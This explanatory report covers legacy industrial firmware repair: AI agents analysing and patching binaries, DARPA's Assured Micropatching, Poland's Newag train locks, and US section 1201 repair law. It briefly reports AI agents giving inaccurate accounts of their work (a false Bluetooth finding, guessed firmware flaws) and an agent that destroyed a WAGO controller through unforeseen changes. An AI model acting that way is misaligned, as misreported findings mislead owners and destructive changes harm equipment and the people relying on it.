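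Identifying the compiler can help an investigation. If a plant has always used one company's engineering software and the program on its controller was compiled with another company's, somebody else probably built it. But knowing the compiler would not have helped in the spring attacks, because the attackers used the manufacturers' own software. The collection also doesn't include Siemens or Rockwell compilers, and its programs come from a public library of building blocks, which are simpler than a whole plant's program.

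Identifying a program's purpose is less useful still, even when the tool gets it right. If an attacker raised the level at which Northby's pump stops from four metres to six, the tank would overflow, but the tool would give the program the same label. Comparing the program with a good backup would reveal the change immediately. For now, these tools are most useful for sorting unfamiliar binaries when no backup exists, and an engineer still has to read the important ones.

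### A false finding that needed a real device

In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) describe using AI agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find flaws in several kinds of software. Some of it was small firmware from real products, which they don't name because the flaws are not yet public.

In one case, an agent reported that a device encrypted its Bluetooth connection with blank keys. The firmware did contain code that set blank keys, but when the researchers insisted on a test, the recorded radio traffic showed that the connection wasn't encrypted and that the device's settings never activated that code. The agent then withdrew its finding. An unencrypted connection may also be a problem, but it needs a different fix, because a patch for the reported flaw would have changed code that never ran.

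To run the test, the agent needed someone to handle the devices, and it asked the researchers to buy equipment for recording Bluetooth traffic, suggesting brands and models. A stronger model might have identified the inactive setting from the firmware alone, but the owner would still have wanted a test before changing anything.

When the researchers simply asked an agent to find flaws in the firmware, it mostly guessed. Most of the suspected flaws in Windows drivers were false, and the researchers didn't have source code for most of those drivers either. The study gives examples of what can go wrong with firmware but doesn't report how many firmware findings were right or wrong.

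AI is also starting to help simulate devices for such tests. *FirmPilot* (Shen, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used agents to get 10,033 firmware images running on ordinary computers, and reached a working web service in 52% of them, compared with 25% for an earlier automated tool and 5% for a general-purpose coding agent. On an older set of images that the earlier tool already handled well, the figure rose only from 79% to 82%. The images came from Linux-based internet devices. A simulated PLC would also need realistic sensors and motors, because a patch that works on the firmware alone could still disrupt the process the PLC controls.

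### Assured Micropatching

The US Defense Department has a lot of old software, and the source code for some of it is no longer available. In 2019 its research agency, DARPA, announced Assured Micropatching, a programme to repair such software directly in binary form. The budget was $50 million, according to the University of Michigan's *$1.8M DARPA project aims to protect cars, trucks and spacecraft from hackers* (2020).

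Even with the source code, the owner needs the compiler and settings that produced the original binary, and after 20 years these may be gone. A different compiler can rearrange nearly all of the binary, so engineers have to retest the whole program after fixing one mistake. In *New kinds of tools for maintaining and sustaining software and firmware* (2025), Sergey Bratus, the programme's first manager, compares this to rebuilding a house to remodel one room.

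A micropatch is a very small change made directly to a binary to remove one flaw. Suppose the firmware in Northby's pump controller sets aside space for a 64-character message but never checks the length of incoming messages. A longer message overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker could use that to take control. A micropatch adds the missing check and leaves nearly everything else where it was. With one tool from the programme, made by Aarno Labs, the average patch changed only four instructions.

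"Assured" refers to the evidence that comes with the patch. DARPA's *Rapidly Patching Legacy Software Vulnerabilities in Mission-Critical Systems* (2019) called for proof that a patch preserves the system's original functions. A tool from the software company Galois compares the old and new binaries and describes when they would behave differently. In Northby, they should differ only when a message is longer than 64 characters. An engineer who knows pumps but can't read binaries could accept the patch based on that description, and would know to reject it if the tool also reported a change to an alarm.

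Such a proof covers only the change, so any other flaws in the original firmware remain in the patched version. The engineer also has to decide whether the change is right, since some equipment at the waterworks might need to send long messages.

The programme tested its tools on heavy vehicles, which contain a lot of firmware. The contractor AIS's job was to plant flaws in truck computers and check the other teams' patches. Bratus describes a progression from small circuit boards to an engine controller with about 500,000 lines of source code, and then to a truck system with about five million. Researchers at a Colorado State University laboratory used a micropatch to stop an attack on an engine's software, according to *Assured Micropatching Hackathon* (Shortridge, 2023), a 49-second DARPA video. The caption leaves out how long the patch took to make and whether other attempts failed.

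DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025), a two-page summary of the results, describes eight tools and names partners including the engine maker Cummins, the US Army and NASA. It states that the proofs cut the time for testing and deploying a patched system from months to days. DARPA had set almost the same goal in 2019, and the summary gives no timings to show that the teams reached it. It also doesn't name any vehicle or plant that runs a micropatch in everyday service.

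Sipma, Baratto and colleagues at Aarno Labs describe a newer tool, Dilipa, which lets a programmer write the fix in something close to ordinary source code. They demonstrated it on three real embedded systems (small computers built into other equipment). Galois now leads a team in a government programme that protects hospital equipment. The team's job is to isolate vulnerable devices on the network instead of patching them.

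### Patches written by AI

Most research on AI and patching assumes that the source code is available. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025 and awarded $8.5 million to three teams, used open-source software, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. Patching also gets little attention. In a survey of research on security agents, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), only 6% of the papers covered writing patches and 5% covered checking them.

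In *SCRIBE*, Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for patching binaries without the original source. It turns one function of a binary into readable code, lets someone edit it, and fits the result back into the binary. They used it to fix 13 of 14 known flaws in standard Linux command-line programs. In patching tasks, 18 people with varied experience succeeded every time with the tool and 3.7% of the time without it. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% with the tool and 0% without it.

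Both the models and the people could write the fix, but they couldn't get the edited code to work inside the old binary. Once conventional software did that part, both succeeded. A waterworks contractor who can program but has never studied firmware might eventually be able to use such a tool, though nobody in this study patched a PLC.

Newer models need less help. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested whether six models could change the behavior of small programs written out as ones and zeros. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 98% of attempts (491 of 500). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 48%, rising to 98% when it also had a disassembler's listing of the instructions. The other four models solved at most 38% even with the listing. The programs were only about 1,500 bytes long, and real firmware can be thousands of times larger. Each task changed one line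 of source code, whereas a typical security fix changes seven.

Opus 5.5 failed 11 times in 1,000 attempts, with and without the listing, and in ten of those failures its edit differed from the correct one by a single bit. One bit can determine whether a program treats a number as possibly negative. If a level sensor in an empty tank read slightly below zero, a controller with the wrong bit would treat the reading as a very large positive number and keep the pump off, as if the tank were overflowing. The patch would work at every normal water level, so a quick test on a half-full tank would not reveal the mistake. A comparison like the one Galois developed should catch it, so it makes sense to check AI-written patches with older verification tools.

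The best result on real device firmware comes from *Match & Mend* (Jänich, Sievers and Kinder, 2026), which presents a tool that copies a fix from the newer version of an open-source component into the old binary, without using a language model. The tool fixed 96% of the targeted flaws in 30 firmware images, taken from the same collection that FirmHive used, and 76% on a controlled benchmark. It needs a published fix to copy, so it can't repair code that only the manufacturer ever had. It would suit a flaw in an open-source TCP/IP stack much better than one in a PLC maker's private protocol.

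### What remains after a patch exists

Suppose a university gives Northby a micropatch for its discontinued pump controller, with proof that the patch changes nothing else. The waterworks may still be unable to install it, because many newer devices accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, a code that can be produced only with the manufacturer's secret key. Changing even one instruction invalidates the signature. Jänich and colleagues give the Amazon Echo and Apple's HomePod as examples of devices that use such signatures, but note that many update systems have no such protection. They argue that the careless security that makes outside patches necessary on cheap devices also makes it possible to install them.

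Removing the signature check from a PLC would be a bad solution because it would also let in altered firmware like that used in the Triton attack. It would be better for the manufacturer to review and sign the outside patch. That should take less work than writing one, but the manufacturer would be vouching for somebody else's change to a product it no longer sells. If the manufacturer has closed, nobody can sign the patch unless someone kept the signing key.

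The patched firmware then has to be tested, which for a pump controller might mean a few days on a spare unit. Safety controllers are harder because their certification normally covers a particular firmware version, so changing even four instructions creates an uncertified one. Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities* describes a micropatching tool that produces evidence for recertification and "should" reduce the whole process from months to days. The time saved depends on whether the certifying body accepts a mathematical proof in place of some of its usual tests. Even then, the proof covers only the code, so somebody still has to check that the valves and motors respond correctly.

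The patch must then wait for an outage, an average of six months at a plant that stops once a year. Cutting the time to write and test a patch from three months to three days would reduce the total from about nine months to about six. An owner could arrange a special outage for a serious flaw, but that costs money and may interrupt the water supply.

Owners who install a patch from outside the manufacturer risk losing their warranty and support. That is a good reason to wait for an official fix while the product is still supported, but the owner of a discontinued controller has little support left to lose. Outside patches therefore make most sense for abandoned equipment, though a contractor who services the whole plant might still refuse to work on an altered controller.

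Liability is harder to resolve. If Northby's pump failed a month after the patch, the manufacturer could blame the altered firmware, and the university could point to its licence, since free software usually comes without a guarantee. The waterworks would probably have to pay for repairs first and argue about the cause later. Proof that the patch changed only one check would help the waterworks in that argument, but it would still have to pay an expert to present the case. The Defense Department can decide how much risk to accept on its own trucks, but a small town has to answer to its residents, insurer and regulator. It may reasonably prefer to restrict access to the controller and leave the firmware alone.

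## Firmware analysis for repair: the Newag trains in Poland

Repairers sometimes have to read firmware against the manufacturer's wishes. In spring 2022 a Polish workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), serviced several trains built by the Polish company Newag and then could not start them. It hired members of Dragon Sector, a Polish hacker group, who got trains running again and reported that the control computers' software contained hidden locks. Newag denies adding any locks and has sued both SPS and the hackers. AI agents could not yet do this kind of work, so the case shows roughly what such a repair used to cost. The labour was expensive, and the legal risk probably added about as much again to the cost.

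### Eleven trains and a missed deadline

Newag delivered eleven of its Impuls electric trains to Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator, in 2017. Trains of this type need a major service after a million kilometres. London Reconnections reports that SPS won the tender for this work. Newag was one of the two losing bidders, according to *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Is Polish rail safe?"), a white paper the company wrote before it sued. The contract, signed in September 2021, gave SPS 60 working days for each train.

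By April 2022 SPS was behind schedule, and both the workshop and the operator asked Newag what it would charge to start a train. Newag first asked for more information. On 26 May it told SPS that data from the train's recorder showed somebody had tampered with the software, and asked SPS to send the train to its factory. SPS denied any tampering and reported the same problem on two more trains. It wanted Newag to send technicians instead, because it had applied for a court-appointed expert to examine the trains where they stood.

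Railway Technology reports that four trains would not start and that the operator then sent them to SPS, but London Reconnections and Newag both say the servicing at SPS came first. Newag's chronology lists four trains stuck at SPS by the end of May, probably the same four.

Faults also appeared outside the workshop. In June the operator reported that two other trains had developed faults before they went for service, and in September it reported similar faults on more trains. Including the trains Newag was asked to diagnose, nine of the eleven appear in Newag's own list of problems. This makes it harder to blame the whole affair on poor work at SPS.

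### What Dragon Sector reported

Three members of the group copied the software from the control computers and decompiled it. They concluded that somebody had deliberately written functions that immobilised a train under certain conditions. The conditions seemed to fit a train that had been in an independent workshop. Woźniak (2024) reports in *Newag admits*, first written for the Polish news site OKO.press, that Poland's national computer emergency team considered the findings trustworthy.

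The group then examined 29 trains from several operators and found locks in 24. It presented the findings at a Warsaw security conference on 5 December 2023 and again in Hamburg three weeks later.

The hackers unlocked trains by changing data stored in the control computer. They did not change the program itself, because a changed program would have needed a new certificate before the train could legally run on public track. On one train, only changing the program would have removed the lock, so they left that train unrepaired.

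### Newag's denial and its explanation

Newag states that it has never installed anything meant to make trains fail or to keep competitors from servicing them. It blames the workshop, SPS, which it says took on a service without the technical documentation, software and licence it required. According to Newag, SPS never asked to buy a licence and asked only for a quotation to start the train. Newag says that people who did not understand the control system failed to get it running and then broke into it.

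Newag also argues that it had no motive, because maintenance makes up about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage the reputation it relies on to sell new trains. The point about reputation is reasonable. The point about maintenance is weaker than it sounds, because 5% of the company's 2020 revenue would be about 66 million zlotys, or roughly €15 million a year.

The explanation would account for a workshop that couldn't finish a job, but not for faults on trains that had not yet gone for service or for locks in other operators' trains. Piotr Wakuła of Koleje Mazowieckie, the operator around Warsaw, told a parliamentary meeting that his company runs 23 types of vehicle and had seen this problem only with these trains.

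Newag's statements about the origin of the locks are also hard to reconcile. In April 2024 its spokesman told Woźniak that the source code contained no locking function, and in the same reply passed on a "theory" that the hackers had changed the software and made the trains "go crazy". But in its lawsuit Newag states that "No modified Software was installed" during the hackers' work. If that is true, the hackers can't have added the locks. Woźniak openly sides with the hackers, but here he is quoting Newag's own documents.

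Someone other than Newag could have altered the software earlier, and Newag suggested in December 2023 that competitors had done so. They would have needed access to several operators' trains, and they had no obvious motive.

A neutral expert could settle much of this by building the software from Newag's source code, using the original compiler and settings, and comparing the result with the software on the trains. If the two matched and contained no lock, Dragon Sector would be wrong. If the trains contained code that the source did not, the next step would be to find out who had installed it.

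### The lawsuit

Newag sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector at the District Court in Warsaw. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) describes the claim as defamation and gross copyright infringement, while Woźniak mentions only copyright. Newag wants almost six million zlotys, about €1.4 million. At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, it asked the judge to close the trial to the public, and the judge refused. The case was still going on in July 2025.

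Much of the copyright argument turns on a decision of the EU's Court of Justice, known as Top System. The court held that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors that affect how it works, even if the correction consists of switching off a function. The purchaser doesn't need the software company's permission. (American law on bypassing locks works differently.)

Newag argues that the decision doesn't apply, for two reasons. First, it says Lower Silesian Railways never obtained the control software or a licence for it, so neither the operator nor its workshop was a lawful holder. Second, it says that if the hackers only changed a stored value, they corrected no error in the program and had no need to decompile it. This second argument is the reason for Newag's surprising statement that nobody installed modified software.

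The second argument is weak. Woźniak compares it to saying that a mechanic who tightened one small screw didn't need to understand the engine. Nobody at SPS knew that a stored value was keeping the trains from running, or which value it was, until somebody had read the program.

The operator seems to have bought the trains without a licence to do anything with the software beyond running it, and Newag says that the 2021 tender for the service did not cover the software either. But a train can't move without its control software, so a company that buys one must acquire some right to use that software. Whether that right is enough to make the company a "lawful purchaser" is probably the most important question for other repairers in the EU.

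Krzysztof Izdebski, a lawyer at the Stefan Batory Foundation, told Woźniak that the case might be a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to discourage public debate. He based this on media descriptions. His suspicion is easier to understand because Newag had also asked Poland's Internal Security Agency to put everyone who attended the Warsaw conference "under special surveillance".

### Official inquiries

Newag and SPS had reported each other to the authorities long before the dispute became public. In June 2022 Newag told prosecutors that somebody had interfered with a train's distance readings. On 28 July SPS complained to the competition office, UOKiK, that Newag was restricting competition. According to Newag, the office declined to open proceedings that year because it considered the matter a civil dispute caused by the operator's failure to secure access to the control system.

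The reports of December 2023 changed the official response. According to Rollingstock World's *Newaggate*, Janusz Cieszyński, a former digital affairs minister, confirmed the findings, and the competition and law enforcement authorities took up the case. A parliamentary group held three hearings between January and March 2024. According to Woźniak, Newag told the group that it had unlocked trains through "diagnostics, verification, and validation", which satisfied neither the operators nor the members of parliament.

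The criminal side is less clear. Newag writes that the Internal Security Agency notified prosecutors of a suspected crime in October 2023, after Newag had complained about interference with its control systems. Polish press reports describe a notice from the same agency a year earlier, which they say was aimed at Newag and concerned manipulation of the trains' software. Prosecutors in Kraków later took over that investigation.

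### What the repair cost, and what AI would change

The hackers' labour on the first trains can be roughly estimated from the dates. SPS first asked Newag for help on 22 April 2022 and complained to the competition office on 28 July. Judging by Newag's chronology, the office received the hackers' report during that complaint. Three specialists working full time from 22 April to 28 July would have worked about 200 days in total, which comes to $160,000 at $800 a day, the invented rate used for the WAGO calculation. The true figure was probably lower, since the hackers are unlikely to have started on the first day or worked on nothing else.

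The $160,000 comes to less than $7,000 for each of the 24 trains, which is small compared with the cost of leaving one out of service. But SPS had to commit to the work before it knew there was anything to find. It also needed people who could read the software of an unfamiliar industrial computer, and few workshops employ anyone with that skill.

An AI agent would help most with reading the firmware, as it did in the Danfoss and WAGO experiments. Neither experiment was a repair, and a train's control system is bigger than either device. But a workshop can often compare a train that won't move with one that runs, and it can see immediately whether a change has worked.

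Suppose an agent cuts the labour by 90%, and the workshop thinks it has a 10% chance of losing a case like Newag's. Newag's claim is worth about $1.5 million.

| Cost to the workshop | By hand | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and testing | $160,000 | $16,000 |
| One-in-ten chance of losing the lawsuit | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | $310,000 | $166,000 |

The labour falls by 90%, but the total falls by less than half, and the table leaves out lawyers' fees (Newag's suit runs to 160 pages). A better model makes little difference to the decision of a workshop that thinks a lawsuit is likely. It matters far more when the manufacturer has closed down or lost interest in the product, because then there may be nobody left to sue the workshop.

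The time saved might matter more than the money saved. If SPS had learned within a week why the first train would not start, it could have taken evidence to the operator and the authorities in April instead of spending the spring exchanging letters with Newag.

An agent's findings would also need careful checking before anyone repeated them in public. Dragon Sector had to convince the national emergency team with its report and then defend it against the manufacturer. Agents sometimes report problems that aren't there, like the one that found blank encryption keys in code that never ran. A workshop that accused a manufacturer of sabotage on evidence like that could rightly lose a defamation case. At least one person who can read the code still has to confirm the finding, although this takes much less time than searching for it.

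### Is a train with altered software safe?

Newag wants any train with signs of unauthorised interference withdrawn from service until a company licensed to use the control software has checked it. In December 2023 it demanded this for the repaired trains. 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked* reports that Newag could not substantiate its claim that the trains might be unsafe.

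The general objection is still serious. A European standard, EN 50128, requires developers of railway software to document and test each change. An outsider who understands one function may not know what else depends on it, and the kind of mistake that stops a pump for a morning could injure people on a train. The AI agent that destroyed a WAGO controller also made changes without foreseeing their effects. Newag also says that SPS had previously fitted wheels and brake discs that did not match the trains' documentation, and that a court confirmed the problem with the discs. If this is right, it is fair to ask how carefully the workshop checks its work.

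The objection applies less well to what Dragon Sector did, because the hackers left the certified program unchanged, as Newag now argues in court. It is difficult to argue both that the hackers modified no software and that their software changes made the trains unsafe. The repaired trains did still need testing, because a wrong stored value can also be dangerous.

Hidden locks are also a safety problem. Certification is meant to ensure that somebody outside the development team knows what the software does, and an undisclosed function defeats that purpose. Dragon Sector also reported that the trains displayed false fault messages. Mechanics who can't trust the messages may replace good parts or, worse, learn to ignore real warnings. If Newag did not write the locks, the danger is greater, because an unknown party changed the control software of passenger trains. Woźniak points out that one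 would expect a manufacturer in that position to work with the people who discovered the change.

Hidden locks can also leave an operator short of trains. An operator can keep spare parts for a door or a motor, but it can't plan for a lock it doesn't know exists. Lower Silesian Railways had trouble with most of its eleven trains within six months. Anyone who learned how to trigger such a lock could also use it for sabotage. Newag itself cites the threat of sabotage groups in explaining why it wrote to the railway regulator in March 2023, and it complains that the hackers' public talks amounted to instructions for attacking trains. The risk of sabotage is a reason to publish less technical detail, but also a reason not to have the locks.

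In that letter, Newag recommended that owners check the integrity of the control software on all their trains once and then seal the service connectors. As far as Newag knows, nobody has acted on this. The check is a good idea as long as someone other than the manufacturer does it, because otherwise the company under suspicion would decide which trains were clean.

Newag and its critics nearly agree that operators should settle access to software when they buy trains. Newag notes that the railway regulator repeatedly told operators to do this in their purchase contracts. Woźniak wants publicly funded equipment to come with source code, full documentation and a licence that lets outside contractors modify it. An operator can most easily get these terms before it signs, while several manufacturers still want the order. Lower Silesian Railways had to ask for help after its trains had stopped,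 when the only company with the source code had lost the bid to repair them.

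## Locked farm machinery and United States copyright law

A John Deere tractor may not work after a farmer correctly fits a new electronic part, because software has to pair the part with the machine. For years Deere gave the full version of that software only to its authorised dealers. In July 2026 the company agreed to share it to settle a suit by five states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. The deal covers only Deere's farm equipment. Owners of other locked machines still depend on exemptions to federal copyright law, which otherwise forbids bypassing a lock, and no repair exemption covers industrial PLCs.

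### Why a tractor repair needs a dealer

According to the FTC, Deere makes the only software tools that can carry out every electronic repair on its equipment. Mechanics use them to pair parts, reset fault codes, reprogram components and restart a machine after an emissions fault shuts it down. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit* (2026) explains that the full tool also gave access to a collection of known problems and solutions that only dealers could search. A farmer who had the right part and could fit it might still have to wait for a dealer's technician.

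The FTC and the states alleged that this delayed repairs and made them more expensive. The cost of a delay depends heavily on the season. Suppose a combine harvester that cuts 150 acres a day breaks down during the wheat harvest, and the farmer pays a contractor $40 an acre while waiting two days for a technician. On these invented figures, the wait costs $12,000, not including the dealer's bill. A farmer who can't find a contractor may lose part of the crop to bad weather. In January, the same fault would cost almost nothing beyond the repair.

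Deere called the lawsuit baseless and denied distributing its tools anticompetitively, according to Raza's *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (2026). It also argued that it couldn't monopolise repair services because it doesn't directly provide them. But a company that decides who gets the only complete tool also decides who can compete for the repairs. In June 2025 a judge refused to give Deere an early win, according to Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026), which allowed the case to continue but did not decide who was right.

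### What Deere agreed to

The FTC, Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere in January 2025, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined a month later. Under the settlement of 8 July 2026, Deere must offer farmers and independent workshops repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have, on "fair and reasonable" terms, for ten years. The National Agricultural Law Center lists seven factors for judging those terms, including what dealers pay and what owners and workshops can afford. Deere must provide most of the tools as soon as the order takes effect, but has until 31 December 2026 to let people diagnose and reprogram machines offline, which will matter on farms with a poor internet connection.

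Dealers are not allowed to retaliate against customers who use the tools. This matters because a farmer may need the same dealer for parts and for the next tractor.

Deere must share any new repair tool once more than half of its American dealer locations have it. The threshold lets the company test a tool with a few dealers first, which is reasonable. It apparently also lets Deere keep a tool at 40% of its dealerships indefinitely without offering it to anyone else.

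The settlement gives the five states $1 million for their costs but no money to farmers. Farmers' compensation comes from a separate class action, filed in 2022, which Deere agreed to settle in April 2026 for $99 million. The fund is for people who have paid Deere or its dealers to repair large farm equipment since January 2018, according to Arnold & Porter's *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Right to Repair Landscape* (2026). Deere promised ten years of access to repair tools in that case too, and stressed that there was no finding of wrongdoing.

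In the summer, both agreements still needed final court approval. The FTC's order gains the force of law only when Judge Iain Johnston signs it, and the FTC listed the case as pending in late July. In August the court gave amended preliminary approval to the farmers' settlement, and Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reported that final approval was expected some time after the new year.

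Lipton (2026) reports in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* that repair advocates welcomed the FTC's deal, but that it also raised questions about why the Trump administration had not gone to trial. A trial might have produced a ruling that other manufacturers had to take seriously, but it would have taken longer, and Deere might have won. For farmers with a broken tractor, the settlement was probably the better result, though it lasts only ten years and a tractor may work for thirty. If Deere breaks the terms, the court can extend the order by at least four years. A separate suit over Deere's construction and forestry equipment continues.

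State laws fill some of the gaps. Colorado's Consumer Right to Repair Agricultural Equipment Act, in force since January 2024, requires manufacturers to supply farmers and independent workshops with parts, software, tools and manuals. Minnesota helped bring the case against Deere but left farm equipment out of the repair law it passed in 2023. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) notes that state repair laws typically treat consumer devices differently from commercial and industrial equipment, and cites California's as an example. These laws therefore offer little to the owner of a PLC. Although states can require manufacturers to supply repair tools, they can't legalize bypassing a lock that federal law protects.

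### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing, without the copyright owner's permission, a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was worried about piracy of digital works, but firmware is also a copyrighted work, so the law covers the firmware in tractors and controllers as well.

Bypassing the password that locks a machine's firmware can be illegal even if everything the mechanic does afterwards, such as a repair, is legal. The U.S. Copyright Office considers repair generally to be fair use, meaning a use of a copyrighted work that needs no permission. A federal appeals court agreed on 1 September 2026 in a case about medical devices (Weld, 2026, *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*).

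A separate ban covers supplying tools or services designed primarily for bypassing locks. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, can exempt certain uses from the ban on bypassing. The Librarian cannot exempt anyone from the ban on supplying tools and services, and an exemption doesn't excuse a breach of contract.

A copyright exemption lets owners of farm vehicles bypass the locks on them to make repairs. The Librarian of Congress renewed it in 2024 after nobody opposed it (Federal Register, 2024). However, a company that sells a tool for bypassing the locks can still break the law, and few farmers can write one themselves. The Deere settlement will probably help more farmers than the exemption has, because it requires the manufacturer to supply repair tools that work without bypassing the locks.

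Congress also wrote some permanent exemptions, which can cover tools for bypassing locks as well as the bypassing itself. The exemption for reverse engineering is meant for making separate programs work together and doesn't fit an ordinary repair. Another exemption covers security testing.

### What the 2024 review granted and refused

In the 2024 review, the repair company iFixit and the advocacy group Public Knowledge asked for an exemption to repair all commercial and industrial equipment. The Register considered each of the four examples they gave.

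| Equipment | Problem the petitioners described | Decision and main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Food equipment in shops and restaurants | Locked error codes, above all on soft-serve ice cream machines | Granted, because locks were blocking repairs |
| Construction equipment | Repairs need the manufacturer's diagnostic kit | Refused, because bypassing the machine's own lock might not be enough without the kit |
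| PLCs | Passwords lost with departed staff or closed vendors | Refused for lack of evidence |
| Business servers, storage and mainframes | Manufacturers keep the keys for their own technicians | Refused, because nothing showed that authorised repair was inadequate |

The exemption for food equipment covers only work that restores a machine to its original specifications or to an authorised revision of them. It does not cover industrial-scale machinery, because the petitioners had no evidence about such machinery.

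The evidence on PLCs included posts from internet forums, where users described passwords that nobody could recover. The National Association of Manufacturers replied that users can often decline to set a password and that recovery methods exist. The petitioners had said that a Siemens controller couldn't be reset, and the association pointed to a support guide that explained how to reset it. The Register concluded that a few examples showed locks interfering with repairs, but that the overall record was inconclusive.

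The refusal is understandable on the evidence the Register had. A support guide works well for customers of Siemens, which is still in business and publishing guides, but it doesn't help anyone whose vendor has closed. The petitioners had raised that problem, and the Register did not address it separately in her reasons.

She had also refused a similar request in 2021 because the evidence was thin. Petitioners must show, with "real, tangible, and concrete" evidence, that harm is more likely than not, and isolated cases or inconvenience don't count. That evidence may be unusually hard to collect for PLCs, because an owner who has bypassed a lock illegally has good reason to keep quiet, and one who gave up and bought a new controller leaves little trace of the failed repair.

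Other parts of the government were more sympathetic. The Justice Department's antitrust division and the FTC argued that more repair options would keep equipment in use longer. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Register must consult, wanted an exemption for all commercial and industrial equipment. The Register answered that such equipment varies too much for one rule to cover.

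The next review is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the office announced on 28 October 2026 that it intended to renew every existing exemption except the one for medical devices. The medical-device exemption drew serious opposition, so its supporters must make their case again, even though the appeals court had accepted the fair-use argument eight weeks earlier. Repair proposals have their own class, split into several subclasses. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later.

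Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The deadline for proposing new ones was 24 August 2026, so if no petition covered PLCs, their owners will probably have to wait for the review after this one.

### A plant owner whose controller's maker has closed

Suppose a factory makes ice cream on a production line run by a PLC, and the company that made the PLC closed in 2016. The line stops, and the controller's diagnostic functions require a password that only the manufacturer knew.

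The factory can replace the PLC and have somebody write a new control program, which is lawful but slow and expensive. It can also look for the password in old service records. A copyright doesn't end when a company closes, so a third option is to ask whoever now owns the firmware's copyright for permission. A creditor or a competitor may have bought the copyright, perhaps without knowing.

It also matters whose work the lock protects. If the password covers only the control program, and the factory's engineer wrote it as part of the job, the factory normally owns the copyright and can give itself permission to bypass the lock. If an outside contractor wrote it, ownership probably depends on the contract.

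| Task | The owner alone | A hired specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the PLC and write a new program | Lawful | Lawful |
| Study firmware that has no lock, in order to repair the PLC | Probably lawful, as fair use | Probably lawful, as fair use |
| Bypass the manufacturer's lock to repair the PLC | No repair exemption | No repair exemption, and offering it as a service may break the second ban |
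| Bypass the lock for good-faith security research | Lawful | Lawful with the owner's authorisation |

Many legacy controllers have no lock to bypass, so the second row will apply to them. Section 1201 is a bigger obstacle for owners of newer equipment, which is more likely to have a lock.

The 2024 exemption covers an ice cream parlour's soft-serve machine, so the owner may bypass the lock to read an error code. The exemption doesn't say who has to do the work, so a mechanic could bypass the lock too. But a business that advertises unlocking as a service would be taking a risk, because the law bans services "primarily designed or produced" for bypassing locks. A mechanic who bypasses a lock once during an ordinary repair could reasonably argue that this doesn't describe the business, though not every small workshop would want to test that argument in court. The Register of Copyrights cited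 a lawsuit over a commercial tool for soft-serve machines to show why owners might be afraid to bypass the locks.

In practice, the factory may decide, perhaps correctly, that nobody is left to sue it. But a specialist with other clients, an insurer or a larger parent company may refuse to rely on that judgment.

The exemption for security research applies to devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, or to systems whose owner or operator has given permission. It covers correcting a flaw as well as finding one, provided that the work avoids harm to the public and mainly serves to make such devices safer. An odd consequence of the last row of the table is that the factory might be allowed to bypass the lock to install a micropatch, but not to find out why the line has stopped.

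### Whether repair locks keep attackers out

Manufacturers often argue that a lock that stops an independent mechanic also stops an attacker. In the 2024 review, technology companies and trade groups warned that letting people bypass locks on business computers could weaken those locks. ACT, which represents app developers, argued that the risk to critical infrastructure outweighed any harm the petitioners had shown. Anthony Rosborough, who spoke for iFixit and the Canadian Repair Coalition, replied that other laws deal with cybersecurity better and that section 1201 is unlikely to deter criminals.

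Rosborough's point about criminals is hard to dispute. Someone willing to shut down a town's water supply won't hesitate to break a copyright rule. The rule deters owners, mechanics and researchers who want to stay within the law. The manufacturers' argument is stronger when applied to the locks and the tools for opening them. A physical or digital lock can slow an attacker down, and if unlocking tools were sold openly, attackers could buy them too.

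How much protection a lock gives depends on what it guards. A signature check keeps out altered firmware, so a repair should leave it in place. Manufacturers can also call a lock on error codes a security measure, but it protects much less, because knowing that a temperature sensor has failed helps an attacker very little.

Whether a lock helps the owner also depends on who knows the password. In the July attacks on American utilities, a password known only to the manufacturer would have kept the attackers out just as effectively as one set by the owner, but it would also have kept out the utilities' own staff when something broke. The petitioners in the PLC case acknowledged that the companies that install controllers disagree about whether to lock the code for security and who should decide.

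A lock that stops an honest mechanic may not stop someone who gets around it through a software flaw, as researchers did in the WAGO and Danfoss experiments. Finding such flaws sometimes requires bypassing a lock. Petitioners for the security exemption cited work on voting machines, phones and devices used in finance, and nobody opposed its renewal in 2024.

Regulators have mostly been sceptical of the manufacturers. In *Nixing the Fix*, a 2021 report to Congress, the FTC found little evidence for manufacturers' reasons for restricting repairs, including security. The report was mainly about consumer goods, and the U.S. Copyright Office points out that the FTC warned against applying one rule to every kind of product. The Register refused the exemption for PLCs because the petitioners had too little evidence of blocked repairs, so her decision did not settle whether the locks make controllers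 safer.

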